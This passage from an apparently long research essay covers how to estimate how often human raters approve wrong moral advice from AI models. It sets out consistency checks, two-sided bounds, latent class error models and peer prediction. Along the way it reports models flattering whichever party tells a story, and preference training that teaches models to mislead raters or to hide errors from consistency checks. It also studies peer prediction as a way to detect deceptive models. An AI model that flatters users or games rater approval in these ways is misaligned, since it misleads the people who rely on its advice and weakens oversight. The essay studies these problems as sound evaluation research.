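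Twenty of the questions formed ten pairs with equivalent wordings. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs, with or without thinking, though two models dropped from ten to nine with thinking on. This is encouraging, but ten pairs are too few to show much, since a model that contradicts itself on 15% of pairs would still get a perfect score about one time in five. Madur, an independent researcher, also wrote the questions himself and did not have ethicists check them.

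Turning on thinking changed the majority verdict on 1 to 9% of the questions. The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each answer, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules), and this label changed on 9 to 19%. Much of the difference between the verdict and label changes could be noise, because the label also varied across the three repeated answers on 4 to 22% of questions.

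Checking only verdicts can still lead to false approval of a model's reasoning. A model could answer "permissible" to all ten descriptions of the care home case but give incompatible reasons, saying in one answer that promises to parents never bind and in another that this promise binds but the danger outweighs it. A check of verdicts alone would give the model a perfect score, even though at least one of its arguments must have a false premise.

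### Bringing in the raters

None of these studies measures false approval. Tennant and colleagues and van Nuenen and Sachdeva used people to check labels and rewrites, not to approve or reject the models' advice. How often a model contradicts itself doesn't determine how often people approve its wrong answers, because raters could reject all of its wrong answers or none of them.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas like the trolley problem. The advice still shifted users' judgments, and they underestimated how much.

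To connect the model's errors with the raters' approval, a researcher can have people rate the answers to each wording. Suppose 20 people rate each of the ten answers about the care home. The seven "permissible" answers get 140 ratings, of which 105 (75%) are approvals, and the three "impermissible" answers get 60, of which 36 (60%) are approvals. Whichever verdict is right, at least 36 approvals are false. If only 3 of the 60 ratings were approvals, that minimum would fall to 3, even though the model's answers would be just as inconsistent.

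Each person should rate only one answer about a given case, because seeing two would reveal the contradiction. All raters should also read the same neutral description of the case. If one group read a sympathetic version and another a cold one, their approval rates could differ because of the description rather than the model's answer. The answers may then need light editing to remove references to details the raters haven't seen.

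The researcher should include cases on which the model never changed its verdict. If raters approved 78% of answers to these stable cases and 75% of answers to the unstable ones, their approval would be a poor guide to when the model's verdict depends on irrelevant details. A larger gap would suggest that raters can sense when a verdict is unstable, although they might only be reacting to how hard the cases are.

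### How training for consistency could hide errors

Developers can train a model to give the same response when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes earlier methods that train a model to produce either the same output or the same internal activity for a plain prompt and an altered version of it. Researchers have mainly used them against sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules).

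If a model recommends the care home only because the daughter has said she favors it, consistency training should help by teaching it to ignore her opinion. But this training rewards agreement between answers, which a model can reach by making its right answers wrong as easily as by correcting its wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten wordings of each of 100 cases. In 50 cases it gives the right verdict seven times, and in the other 50 it gives the right verdict three times. Training then makes it give its more common verdict in each case for all ten wordings.

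| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the 50 cases it mostly got right | 150 | 0 |
| Wrong answers in the 50 cases it mostly got wrong | 350 | 500 |
| Total wrong answers (of 1,000) | 500 | 500 |
| Errors that the consistency check guarantees | 300 | 0 |

The model makes the same number of errors as before, but the check no longer detects any. If the model had started with more cases that it mostly got wrong, training would have increased its errors and still given it the same perfect score.

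Raters might also become more likely to approve the errors that remain. Wen and colleagues' raters noticed when the original reading model switched sides partway through an argument, but training removed that clue. Consistency across separate conversations differs from consistency within an argument, but it could similarly remove a clue for someone who asks a question twice to see whether the answer changes.

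Improving one kind of consistency may not improve the others. As a simple stand-in for training, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise is only five questions out of 104, so it could be chance, but it is still no evidence that the model had become more coherent in general.

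A developer who trains a model on reworded cases should leave some other consistency checks out of the training, such as reversing the order of the reasons. She should also test the model on cases with settled verdicts, where she can see whether the answers that changed became right or wrong. If the model becomes more consistent on those cases without becoming more accurate, she has no reason to treat greater consistency on contested cases as better moral reasoning.

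## Reversed verdicts: testing whether people accept opposite conclusions

A consistency check finds errors only when a model contradicts itself, and developers can train a model not to. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking the model to argue first that the daughter may move her father into a care home, then that she may not, and showing each argument to a randomly chosen half of the raters. Suppose 70% of the first half and 55% of the second half accept the verdict they were shown. The two verdicts contradict each other, so many people have accepted a wrong one, and the researcher can conclude this without knowing which it is.

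Testing whether people accept opposite verdicts works on the most divisive questions, needs no experts, and counts approvals by people rather than contradictions by a model. It also helps show when people's approval is no evidence that a system's verdict is right, because they would have accepted the opposite verdict just as readily.

### The two-sided bound

Let $a$ be the share of raters who approve the case for a verdict and $b$ the share who approve the case for its denial, where approving a case means accepting its conclusion. If the verdict is right, the case for its denial is the wrong output, so the false positive rate $F$ on this question is $b$. If the verdict is wrong, the rate is $a$. Either way,

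$$F \ge \min(a, b)$$

The same reasoning can be used to detect a rise in false approval during training. Suppose 50% of raters approve the case for moving the father and 40% approve the case against it, and preference training raises these figures to 70% and 55%. False approval has then risen whichever side is right. It rose from 40% to 55% if the daughter may move him, and from 50% to 70% if she may not.

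The researcher can tell whether false approval rose or fell only if both rates move in the same direction. Had they gone from 50% and 40% to 70% and 30%, false approval would have risen by 20 points if the first verdict is wrong, or fallen by 10 if the second is. The researcher also cannot tell whether raters have become worse at separating right from wrong. In the first example, their discrimination improved from 10 points to 15 if the daughter may move her father, but worsened from −10 to −15 if she may not.

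The two conclusions must be incompatible. "She may move him" and "she may keep him at home" can both be true, so people who accept them haven't necessarily made a mistake. "She must move him" and "she must not move him" can't both be true. They can both be false, but then every approval is false and the bound still holds.

A researcher also has to calculate the bound separately for each question. In this invented example, raters lean heavily toward one side of each question:

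| | Approve the case for | Approve the case against | Lowest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Question 2 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both questions pooled | 50% | 50% | 10%, not 50% |

The raters may have been right both times, with only 10% of them approving each wrong argument. Pooling hides this because "for" is the popular side of one question and the unpopular side of the other. For $n$ questions, the correct bound is the average of the separate minimums, which is never higher than the minimum of the averages:

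$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(a_i,b_i)\;\le\;\min(\bar a,\bar b)$$

The method therefore needs many ratings, because each question must have enough raters of its own. If the true rates are 50% and 50% and 20 people read each side, the smaller of the two measured rates will average about 44%. Small samples therefore make the bound too low on average, which is safer than making it too high. Even with only 20 raters a side, 100 questions would take 4,000 ratings.

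Raters can make mistakes even when the bound is zero. If they all approve the case for a wrong verdict and none approve the case against it, the false positive rate is 100% but the bound is 0%.

The bound can also be high when the arguments misled no one. If half of the raters already thought the daughter may move her father, half thought she may not, and everyone ignored the arguments, both rates would be 50%. Half of the raters would be wrong, but not because of the model. The researcher can check for this by asking a third group the question without any argument.

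She can also add the two rates. If each person would accept exactly one of the two verdicts, regardless of which argument they read, the rates would sum to 100%. In the example, they sum to 125% after training, so at least 25% of people would have accepted either verdict after reading an argument for it. Before training they summed to 90%, so it's possible that no one would have.

### Giving comparable people opposite advice

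The best-known experiment of this kind took place in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. For *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. As they reworded and repeated the question, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind.

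They then recruited 1,851 US residents, who each read one of these answers and then judged one of two trolley dilemmas like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's. Participants judged either whether to divert the trolley (the switch dilemma) or whether to push a large stranger into its path (the bridge dilemma). Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others saw it attributed to "a moral advisor".

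People were more likely to approve of the sacrifice after advice in favor of it than after advice against it, in both dilemmas and under both labels. When the bridge advice was labeled as coming from a "moral advisor", most people approved of pushing the stranger after reading the case for it, and most disapproved after reading the case against it. Both $a$ and $b$ were therefore above 50%, so a majority of one group held a wrong verdict, whichever verdict is right. The advice had almost the same effect when people knew it came from a chatbot, though the difference between the labels in the bridge dilemma was close to statistical significance (p = 0.054).

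These results come from only 767 people, or 41% of those recruited. Krügel and colleagues dropped everyone who couldn't identify both the advisor and the advice. Attention checks are sensible, but this one came after the advice, so it may have undone some of the random assignment. For example, if people who rejected the advice also tended to forget what it was, dropping them would exaggerate its influence.

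Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without advice. That figure alone doesn't show that they underestimated the advice's effect, because the advice may have changed only one judgment in five. But the judgments people said they would have made by themselves still depended on which advice they had read. Comparable groups should have given similar answers, so some people must have underestimated the effect. Participants were also more confident in themselves than in others. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgments without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

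The experiment didn't test whether the arguments persuaded people or whether a recommendation alone would have worked as well. The same team studied this question in 2025 by giving some people advice without reasons.

A few sentences about a trolley might affect people only briefly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations and checked whether the effect lasted. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles (duties and rules) and one that argued from utilitarian principles (overall results).

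In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time without help.

The researchers calculated a utilitarian score and a deontological score for each person. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small, and both principles forbid the harm. In the usual version of this method, the utilitarian score is the share of harms a person rejects when the benefit is small minus the share they reject when it is large. Someone who rejects nine of the ten small-benefit harms and four of the ten large-benefit harms scores 0.5. The deontological score is the share rejected when the benefit is large, divided by one minus the utilitarian score. For the same person,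 that is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and left the other about the same. If the scores follow bell curves, we can convert the published effect sizes into the chance that a random member of one group outscored a random member of the other. A 50% chance would mean no difference between the groups.

| | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
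| Utilitarian score higher in the utilitarian chatbot's group | 76% | 70% |
| Deontological score higher in the deontological chatbot's group | 74% | 65% |

Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay and take the persistence as a sign that people had internalized the principles. But the gap between the groups on the deontological score shrank by about two-fifths, which is more than slight. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Still, mere politeness toward a chatbot is unlikely to explain an effect that lasted two weeks.

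A second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot had higher utilitarian scores, and those who had talked to the deontological one had higher deontological scores and lower utilitarian ones. Participants then rated 11 policy proposals on subjects the chatbots hadn't discussed, such as abortion, vaccination and gun ownership. A statistical analysis linked the rise in deontological scores to lower support for ten of the proposals and a lower intention to vote for all 11. It found no such indirect effect for the utilitarian chatbot. An indirect effect estimates only one way the conversations could have changed people's views, so total support for a policy could still have stayed the same if they also influenced people in the opposite direction.

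The study shows that chatbots can move comparable people in opposite directions for weeks, but its scores don't give a two-sided bound because they pool the dilemmas, including the half in which the two principles agree. To find the bound, a researcher would have to compare, for each of the ten conflicting dilemmas, the share of people who accepted the harm after talking to the utilitarian chatbot with the share who rejected it after talking to the deontological one.

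### Models that clear both parties

Outside experiments, users often signal which side a model should argue by telling the story from their own point of view. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested whether models side with whoever is asking. They took 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which forum users had cleared the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. They then asked 11 models whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts.

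In one pair, a parent told a daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid", and the daughter later refused to help the parent. GPT-4o cleared whichever of them told the story, while Google's Gemini cleared only the daughter.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a single answer makes it hard to tell whether a model is affirming someone too readily. The parent and the daughter would each have received a plausible reply, with no reason to suspect that the other had received one too. They also report that datasets used for preference training reward social sycophancy, the researchers' term for protecting a user's self-image too much. If so, the raters behind those datasets may have helped teach models this behavior.

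A model can clear both narrators without contradicting itself. The forum lets voters say that nobody was at fault, but the models could only answer whether the narrator was in the wrong, so a model that blamed nobody would have had to clear both. A model answering at random would clear both narrators in 25% of the conflicts, so the baseline for the 48% is 25% rather than zero.

The retelling may also have caused some of the double clearances. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a project from a five-week course, reports that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If a retelling left out the worst thing the narrator did, clearing the narrator was a reasonable response to what the model had read. Keeping only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though Wang still found substantial sycophancy.

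Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each model both through its API, which developers use to send prompts from their own software, and through the website that ordinary users see.

| Model | Both narrators cleared, API | Both narrators cleared, website |
|---|---|---|
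| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the models cleared both narrators much more often on the website than through the API, while DeepSeek's cleared both much less often. Klem and Peters ran each pair three times on the websites and got the same result every time in 91.4% of cases, so chance can't explain such large gaps. They suggest that the cause may be extra instructions companies give their website versions to be warm and supportive, but their experiment couldn't identify the cause. Most studies of sycophancy use the API, so their results may not describe the answers people rate.

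Neither study asked people whether they approved of the models' answers. If a model clears both people in 430 of 1,000 conflicts, and 80% of those 860 people accept its verdict, there will be 688 approvals. If someone was at fault in each conflict, at most 430 of those approvals can be right, so at least 258 are false. The 80% is invented, but a researcher could measure it fairly simply by recruiting pairs of people who had been in a real conflict with each other and showing each of them the model's answer to their own account. This would also avoid needing a model to retell the story.

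### When a rater withdraws approval

The two-sided bound compares different people, but a researcher can also show one person an argument, record their verdict, and then present the other side. If the person switches, at least one of their verdicts was wrong, though the switch alone doesn't show which. The first approval may have been false, and the person recognized the error after seeing the second argument. Or the first approval may have been right, and the second argument misled them.

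In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) measured how often people reverse their moral verdicts. They tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged the switch dilemma and a version of the bridge dilemma on a six-point scale. For each dilemma, the experimenter reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing a counterargument to it. Participants read the counterargument aloud and judged the dilemma again.

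Across both age groups, 32.3% of participants moved to the other side of the scale in the switch dilemma and 36.9% in the bridge dilemma. Older people changed sides more often (39.2% against 23.2% in the switch dilemma, and 40.5% against 32.1% in the bridge dilemma), but the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. People were more likely to change sides if they had found the judgment difficult, and in the switch dilemma also if they had been less confident. Their general trust in AI made no clear difference.

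The 32.3% corresponds to 42 people. If the switch dilemma has a right answer, each of them gave one right verdict and one wrong one, so at least 42 of the 260 verdicts on it (16%) were wrong.

This doesn't mean that the counterarguments misled anyone. At the start, 84 participants approved of diverting the trolley and saw an argument against it, while 46 disapproved and saw an argument for it. If all 42 people who switched came from the 84, and diverting the trolley is wrong, every switch was a correction. A researcher needs the share who switched in each direction to set a minimum on how often people accepted a wrong counterargument. Even then, the two groups differ because they started with different views.

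Tamura and colleagues say that their design can't distinguish sensible changes of mind from undue persuasion, and that they can't attribute the effect to AI in particular because they had no counterarguments from people for comparison. The participants' first verdicts were also their own rather than approvals of an AI's argument, so the experiment is only a partial model of withdrawn approval.

Three changes to the design would make a withdrawal easier to interpret. The first is to balance the order, so that half of the raters read the case for moving the father first and the other half read the case against first. Both halves end up reading the same arguments. If 58% of one half and 60% of the other then think the daughter may move him, people are probably weighing the arguments, and those who switched did so because of what the second argument added. If the figures are 40% for those who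 read the case for moving him first and 70% for those who read it last, at least 30% of people would have reached a different verdict had they read the same arguments in the other order. Many of the withdrawals were then due to which side people read last.

A delay helps to separate a real change of mind from a wish to please the experimenter. Participants who have just read a counterargument aloud, with the experimenter in the room, may feel they are supposed to respond to it. If they return to their first verdict when someone else asks them two weeks later, the counterargument probably hadn't convinced them. If they keep the new verdict, they may have corrected an error or acquired a lasting one. Lyu and colleagues found that both chatbots had lasting effects even though their principles conflict, so persistence alone doesn't show which happened.

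The third change is to add a control group that rates the same case twice with no argument in between. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains why some people would switch even without an argument. Survey research since the 1960s has found that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and that their answers to the same political question months apart can be almost unrelated. If 10% of the control group switch and 32% switch after a counterargument, the argument accounts for only about 22 points. Tamura and colleagues had no such group. They counted a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" as a reversal, so some of the changes may have been ordinary variation near the middle of the scale. The link between low confidence and switching fits that explanation, although people who are unsure should also be easier to persuade.

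Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets of people's ratings of AI and found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts. They recommend excluding or downweighting answers that don't reflect any real preference. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what people value. In a study of false approval, though, excluding those answers could remove the people whom a persuasive model affects most, so a researcher should report the results with and without them.

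### Defending a view they never stated

People sometimes reverse a moral judgment without hearing any argument against it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9 on a paper survey attached to a clipboard. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime.

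The survey used a magic trick to reverse some of the statements participants had rated. When participants turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper bearing those statements stuck there. When they turned back to the page, it showed the opposite statements beside their original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

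Participants failed to correct slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Three judges who didn't know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations and unanimously found that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants missed reversals of strong opinions as well as weak ones. The undetected reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points, and people missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an extreme rating of 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

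Perhaps some participants noticed the reversal but were too polite to mention it. The researchers tried to prevent this by saying they had no agenda and wouldn't judge anyone's views. Participants could also claim to have ticked the wrong box, and many did. Afterward, the researchers explained the trick, and if a participant then said they had felt something was wrong, the researchers counted that as detection.

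Hall and colleagues consider whether attitudes that people can reverse so easily are real. They are reluctant to conclude that half of their participants had no views on the most prominent moral issues in the country, or that rating scales are meaningless. They also suggest that some flexibility may be reasonable on questions this complex.

The most important finding for false approval is that people gave coherent reasons for views they hadn't expressed. Researchers often ask raters to explain their ratings, as Wen and colleagues did, and the explanations can reveal which errors people missed. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater held the view before being asked. The finding also makes withdrawn approvals harder to interpret. If a rater approves an argument on Monday and condemns it on Friday, with good reasons both times, a researcher can't use those reasons to decide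 which judgment to count as the mistake.

### What raters have to accept

Changing someone's verdict is different from winning their approval. A person may dismiss a chatbot's advice as shallow but still come away less sure that pushing the stranger is wrong, or may admire an argument and keep their own view. In the experiment by Tamura et al., participants rated the switch counterarguments an average of 3.5 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet about two-thirds kept their verdict. Krügel et al. and Lyu et al. found that opposite advice can lead people to opposite verdicts, but they didn't ask whether participants approved of the advice. Their experiments therefore don't show how people would have rated it if a company had been collecting ratings for training.

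A rater who approves two opposing arguments may not have contradicted herself either. A teacher can give top marks to two essays that reach opposite conclusions, and good essays on either side scored almost the same on MoReBench's criteria. The two-sided bound applies only if approval means accepting the conclusion. For example, 70% of raters might call the case for moving the father well argued, and 65% might say the same of the case against. If only 45% and 30% accept the conclusions, the bound is 30%, not 65%. Researchers should therefore ask about the conclusion and the quality of the argument separately. A thumbs-up could mean that the user accepted the conclusion, thought it was well argued, or just found the reply helpful, so applying the bound to ordinary ratings would overstate what those ratings show.

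The result also depends on how the researcher obtains the two arguments. A model assigned a side may write a more forceful argument than usual because it can leave out caveats. It may also hedge or argue weakly if the assigned side contradicts the verdict it would normally give. Raters might approve 60% of the arguments a model writes on assignment and 75% of its ordinary answers, or the reverse. The bound therefore applies only to the arguments that raters saw. When sides are assigned, it shows how easily the model can win approval for a wrong verdict, not how often it does so in normal use.

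Krügel and colleagues avoided this problem because ChatGPT had argued for both sides without being told to. Their approach is harder to use with a model that nearly always gives the same verdict, and choosing only cases where the verdict varies would leave out the model's most consistent errors. A better design would add a third group of raters who see the model's ordinary answer. If they approve it about as often as another group approves the assigned argument for the same verdict, assigning the verdict probably hasn't changed approval much on that side. The researcher still can't make this comparison for the opposite verdict, because the model never defends it unless asked.

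## Agreement among raters: estimating error rates by statistics alone

Planted flaws, reworded cases and opposing arguments take work to prepare, and a company may have only ordinary ratings of ordinary outputs. If several people rated each output, the pattern of their agreement contains more information than the approval rate does. Medical researchers have long used such patterns to estimate the error rates of diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists.

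The method can be very accurate. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) used only the results of two imperfect skin tests for tuberculosis to estimate that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of people with the disease. Among 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. If raters resemble diagnostic tests, with soundness as the disease and approval as a positive result, a researcher could estimate their false positive rates without knowing which outputs are sound.

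This success is a little less relevant than it looks, because the 362 patients came from the same earlier study as one of the groups used for the estimate. The comparison also covered only missed cases, whereas false approval corresponds to a healthy person testing positive.

### How agreement reveals errors

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when the true answers are unavailable. It uses a latent class model, which assumes that every item belongs to a hidden category (here, sound or unsound) and that raters judge that category with some error.

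*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives an example in which three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening around the lungs. The calculation starts by treating the majority opinion as the truth, which gives 76 men (4.5%) with thickening and a rough error rate for each reader. It then uses those error rates to estimate how likely each man is to have thickening, and re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

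In the final estimates, 5.4% of the men had thickening. Reader 2 wrongly reported it in 3.5% of the men without it, compared with about 1% for each of the other readers, so a positive report from reader 2 is weaker evidence. A man has about a 6% chance of having thickening if only reader 2 reported it, but about a 27% chance if only reader 1 did.

This method needs at least three raters. With $R$ raters there are $2R+1$ unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of items that are sound. The ratings provide $2^R-1$ independent proportions for estimating them. Two raters provide only three proportions for five unknowns, while three raters provide seven proportions for seven unknowns.

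Walter and Irwig point out that reader 2 may have been less accurate or just applied different criteria. The results also fit a third explanation, that readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. For X-rays, a researcher could use a better scan to find out which explanation is right.

### Two raters and two groups of outputs

Hui and Walter found a way to manage with two raters by using two groups of items. Let $p_g$ be the share of sound outputs in group $g$, and let $T_h$ and $F_h$ be the rates at which rater $h$ approves sound and unsound outputs. If $A_{gh}$ is the rater's approval rate in that group and $B_g$ is the share of outputs that both raters approve, then

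$$A_{g1} = p_gT_1 + (1-p_g)F_1, \qquad A_{g2} = p_gT_2 + (1-p_g)F_2$$

$$B_g = p_gT_1T_2 + (1-p_g)F_1F_2$$

Two groups give six equations for six unknowns ($p_1$, $p_2$, $T_1$, $T_2$, $F_1$ and $F_2$). Rearranging them shows where the information comes from:

$$B_g - A_{g1}A_{g2} = p_g(1-p_g)(T_1-F_1)(T_2-F_2)$$

The left side is how much more often both raters approve than they would by chance. The right side is what this excess would be if it came entirely from the raters' discrimination.

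In an invented example, one rater approves 66% of group 1, the other approves 56%, and both approve the same 45.6%. In group 2, the figures are 48%, 38% and 25.8%. Two solutions fit these numbers exactly.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs in group 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Sound outputs in group 2 | 30% | 70% |
| Rater 1 approves sound / unsound outputs | 90% / 30% | 30% / 90% |
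| Rater 2 approves sound / unsound outputs | 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% |

Solution B swaps the names of the two categories. To choose A, the researcher has to assume that the raters are better than chance. That assumption seems safe for a medical test that doctors find useful, but less safe for moral questions on which the raters may share a prejudice.

The groups must also contain different shares of sound outputs, and each rater must be equally accurate in both. The second requirement rules out the most tempting choice of groups, a model's outputs before and after preference training. Suppose 60% of outputs are sound both before and after training, two raters each approve 80% of sound outputs at both times, and training raises their false positive rate from 40% to 65%. The increase in false approval would then appear as an improvement in the model, because Hui and Walter's equations would give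 a constant false positive rate of about 30% and a rise in sound outputs from 75% to 97%.

Ranking models requires less than estimating error rates, but it depends on a similar assumption. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a single judge giving approve-or-reject ratings can rank models correctly, even with unknown error rates, if those rates are the same for every model and the judge is better than chance. With three or more rating levels, these conditions do not guarantee a correct ranking, however many judges or ratings there are.

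### When an argument persuades everyone

All of these calculations assume that raters err independently of one another, both on sound outputs and on unsound ones. Hui and Walter think this is reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But raters all read the same text, so an argument that misleads one will often mislead the others.

Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs are sound and 40 are unsound. Every rater approves the 60 sound outputs and the same 20 unsound ones, which are especially persuasive, so the false positive rate is 50%. A latent class model, given 80 unanimous approvals and 20 unanimous rejections, estimates that 80 outputs are sound and that the false positive rate is zero.

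If three raters had each approved half of the 40 unsound outputs independently, they would have disagreed on about 30 of them, and those disagreements would have revealed their errors. Here the raters all approved the same 20, so there are no disagreements to reveal the errors. Adding a hundred more raters who approve the same 20 would make the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

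The problem also arises when raters disagree. Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of approving any sound or persuasive output and a 10% chance of approving any of the 20 clumsy ones. The model then estimates a false positive rate of 10%, though the true rate is still 50%. Because the model fits the data perfectly, the usual test of fit, which requires at least four raters, would not detect the error. The model has correctly sorted the outputs into persuasive and unpersuasive ones, but the researcher has mistaken these groups for sound and unsound.

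### Mixed panels

One possible remedy is to recruit raters who are likely to make different mistakes, such as laypeople, philosophers and language models, but adding just one better rater may backfire. Suppose two laypeople approve the 60 sound outputs and the 20 persuasive but unsound ones, while a philosopher approves only the 60. A latent class model fitted to these ratings estimates that 80 outputs are sound, that the laypeople made no mistakes, and that the philosopher wrongly rejected a quarter of the sound outputs.

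Torrance (1994), in a master's thesis that Walter supervised, describes the same pattern for medical tests. When some observers make the same errors, the model underestimates their error rates and overestimates those of any independent observers on the panel.

With two philosophers and two laypeople, the ratings would no longer fit a model with two categories. The researcher could add a third category for the 20 outputs that only the laypeople approve. Identifying this group would be useful, but she couldn't tell from the statistics whether the philosophers noticed real errors or shared an overly strict professional standard.

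Using language models as raters may add less independence than their number suggests, because preference training teaches them to write what human raters approve. A researcher might make raters' errors more independent by giving some raters the full answer and others only a plain list of its premises and conclusion. Fluent writing couldn't mislead the second group, but both groups could still accept the same false moral premise.

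### Allowing for correlated errors

A statistical model can allow for shared errors instead of assuming that raters err independently. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this on 250 answers to reasoning questions. People had already marked the answers as correct or incorrect, and seven language models judged each answer ten times under three sets of instructions.

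The repeated judgments were strongly correlated. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings of outputs in the same true category, $N$ ratings contain as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the half of the study that used a balanced benchmark, $\rho$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between one and two. These were repeated answers from one model, and different people would probably be less correlated. But even a correlation of 0.2 would make an unlimited number of raters worth only five independent ones.

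Zhang and Martinez fitted the standard model, which assumes independence, in 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the rate calculated from the human labels, and it always underestimated the judges' total error. They then let each answer have its own tendency to win approval, which added one unknown parameter, the correlation. On the balanced benchmark, the new intervals contained the right false positive rate in about 90% of settings.

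Much of that improvement came from reporting greater uncertainty. The new intervals were 53 points wide on average, so a typical one might run from 20% to 73%. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate (the false positive rate plus the false rejection rate) of 25%, the new model still underestimated that total by about 19 points. Zhang and Martinez prove that no number of ratings can identify the error rates when the correlation is 1, as in the example with 20 persuasive outputs.

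### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores people by how well their answers help predict other people's. It may offer a way to pay raters without an answer key, because it doesn't simply reward them for joining the majority. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

Several models answer the same question. A separate language model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one model's answer, then estimates it again after reading another's. The score of the model whose answer it read, the source, is

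$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{target's answer})$$

The procedure repeats this for every pair of models and adds up the scores. An answer earns points if it makes the other answers easier to predict.

This method can reward honest dissent. Suppose raters approve 80% of outputs. If one rater rejects an output, another has a 50% chance of rejecting it too, and if one approves, another has an 87.5% chance of approving. A rater earns only 0.09 points when both approve, because approval was likely anyway. She earns 0.92 when both reject and loses 0.47 when they disagree. If she thinks an output is bad, she can expect to gain 0.22 points by rejecting it or lose 0.19 by pretending to approve.

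Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. They also prove an approximate version for large groups whose beliefs vary but come from the same population.

The researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions with known answers, which they used only to check the results. A model trained to give deceptive answers regained most of its lost accuracy when they trained it on peer prediction scores, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as the model in training. The scores also separated honest from deceptive models better when the predictor was much weaker than those models. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their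 size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor depends more on what the source has written because it can't work out the answer itself. The effect of predictor size wasn't entirely regular. When they tested honest and deceptive versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the honest version scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one.

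One of their tests used the misleading reading model from Wen and colleagues' experiment, and again the scores worked better with weaker predictors. But the test counted everything that model wrote as deceptive and everything from an ordinary Llama 2 model as honest, so it measured whether the scores could distinguish the two models. That is easier than finding the answers that would mislead a reader.

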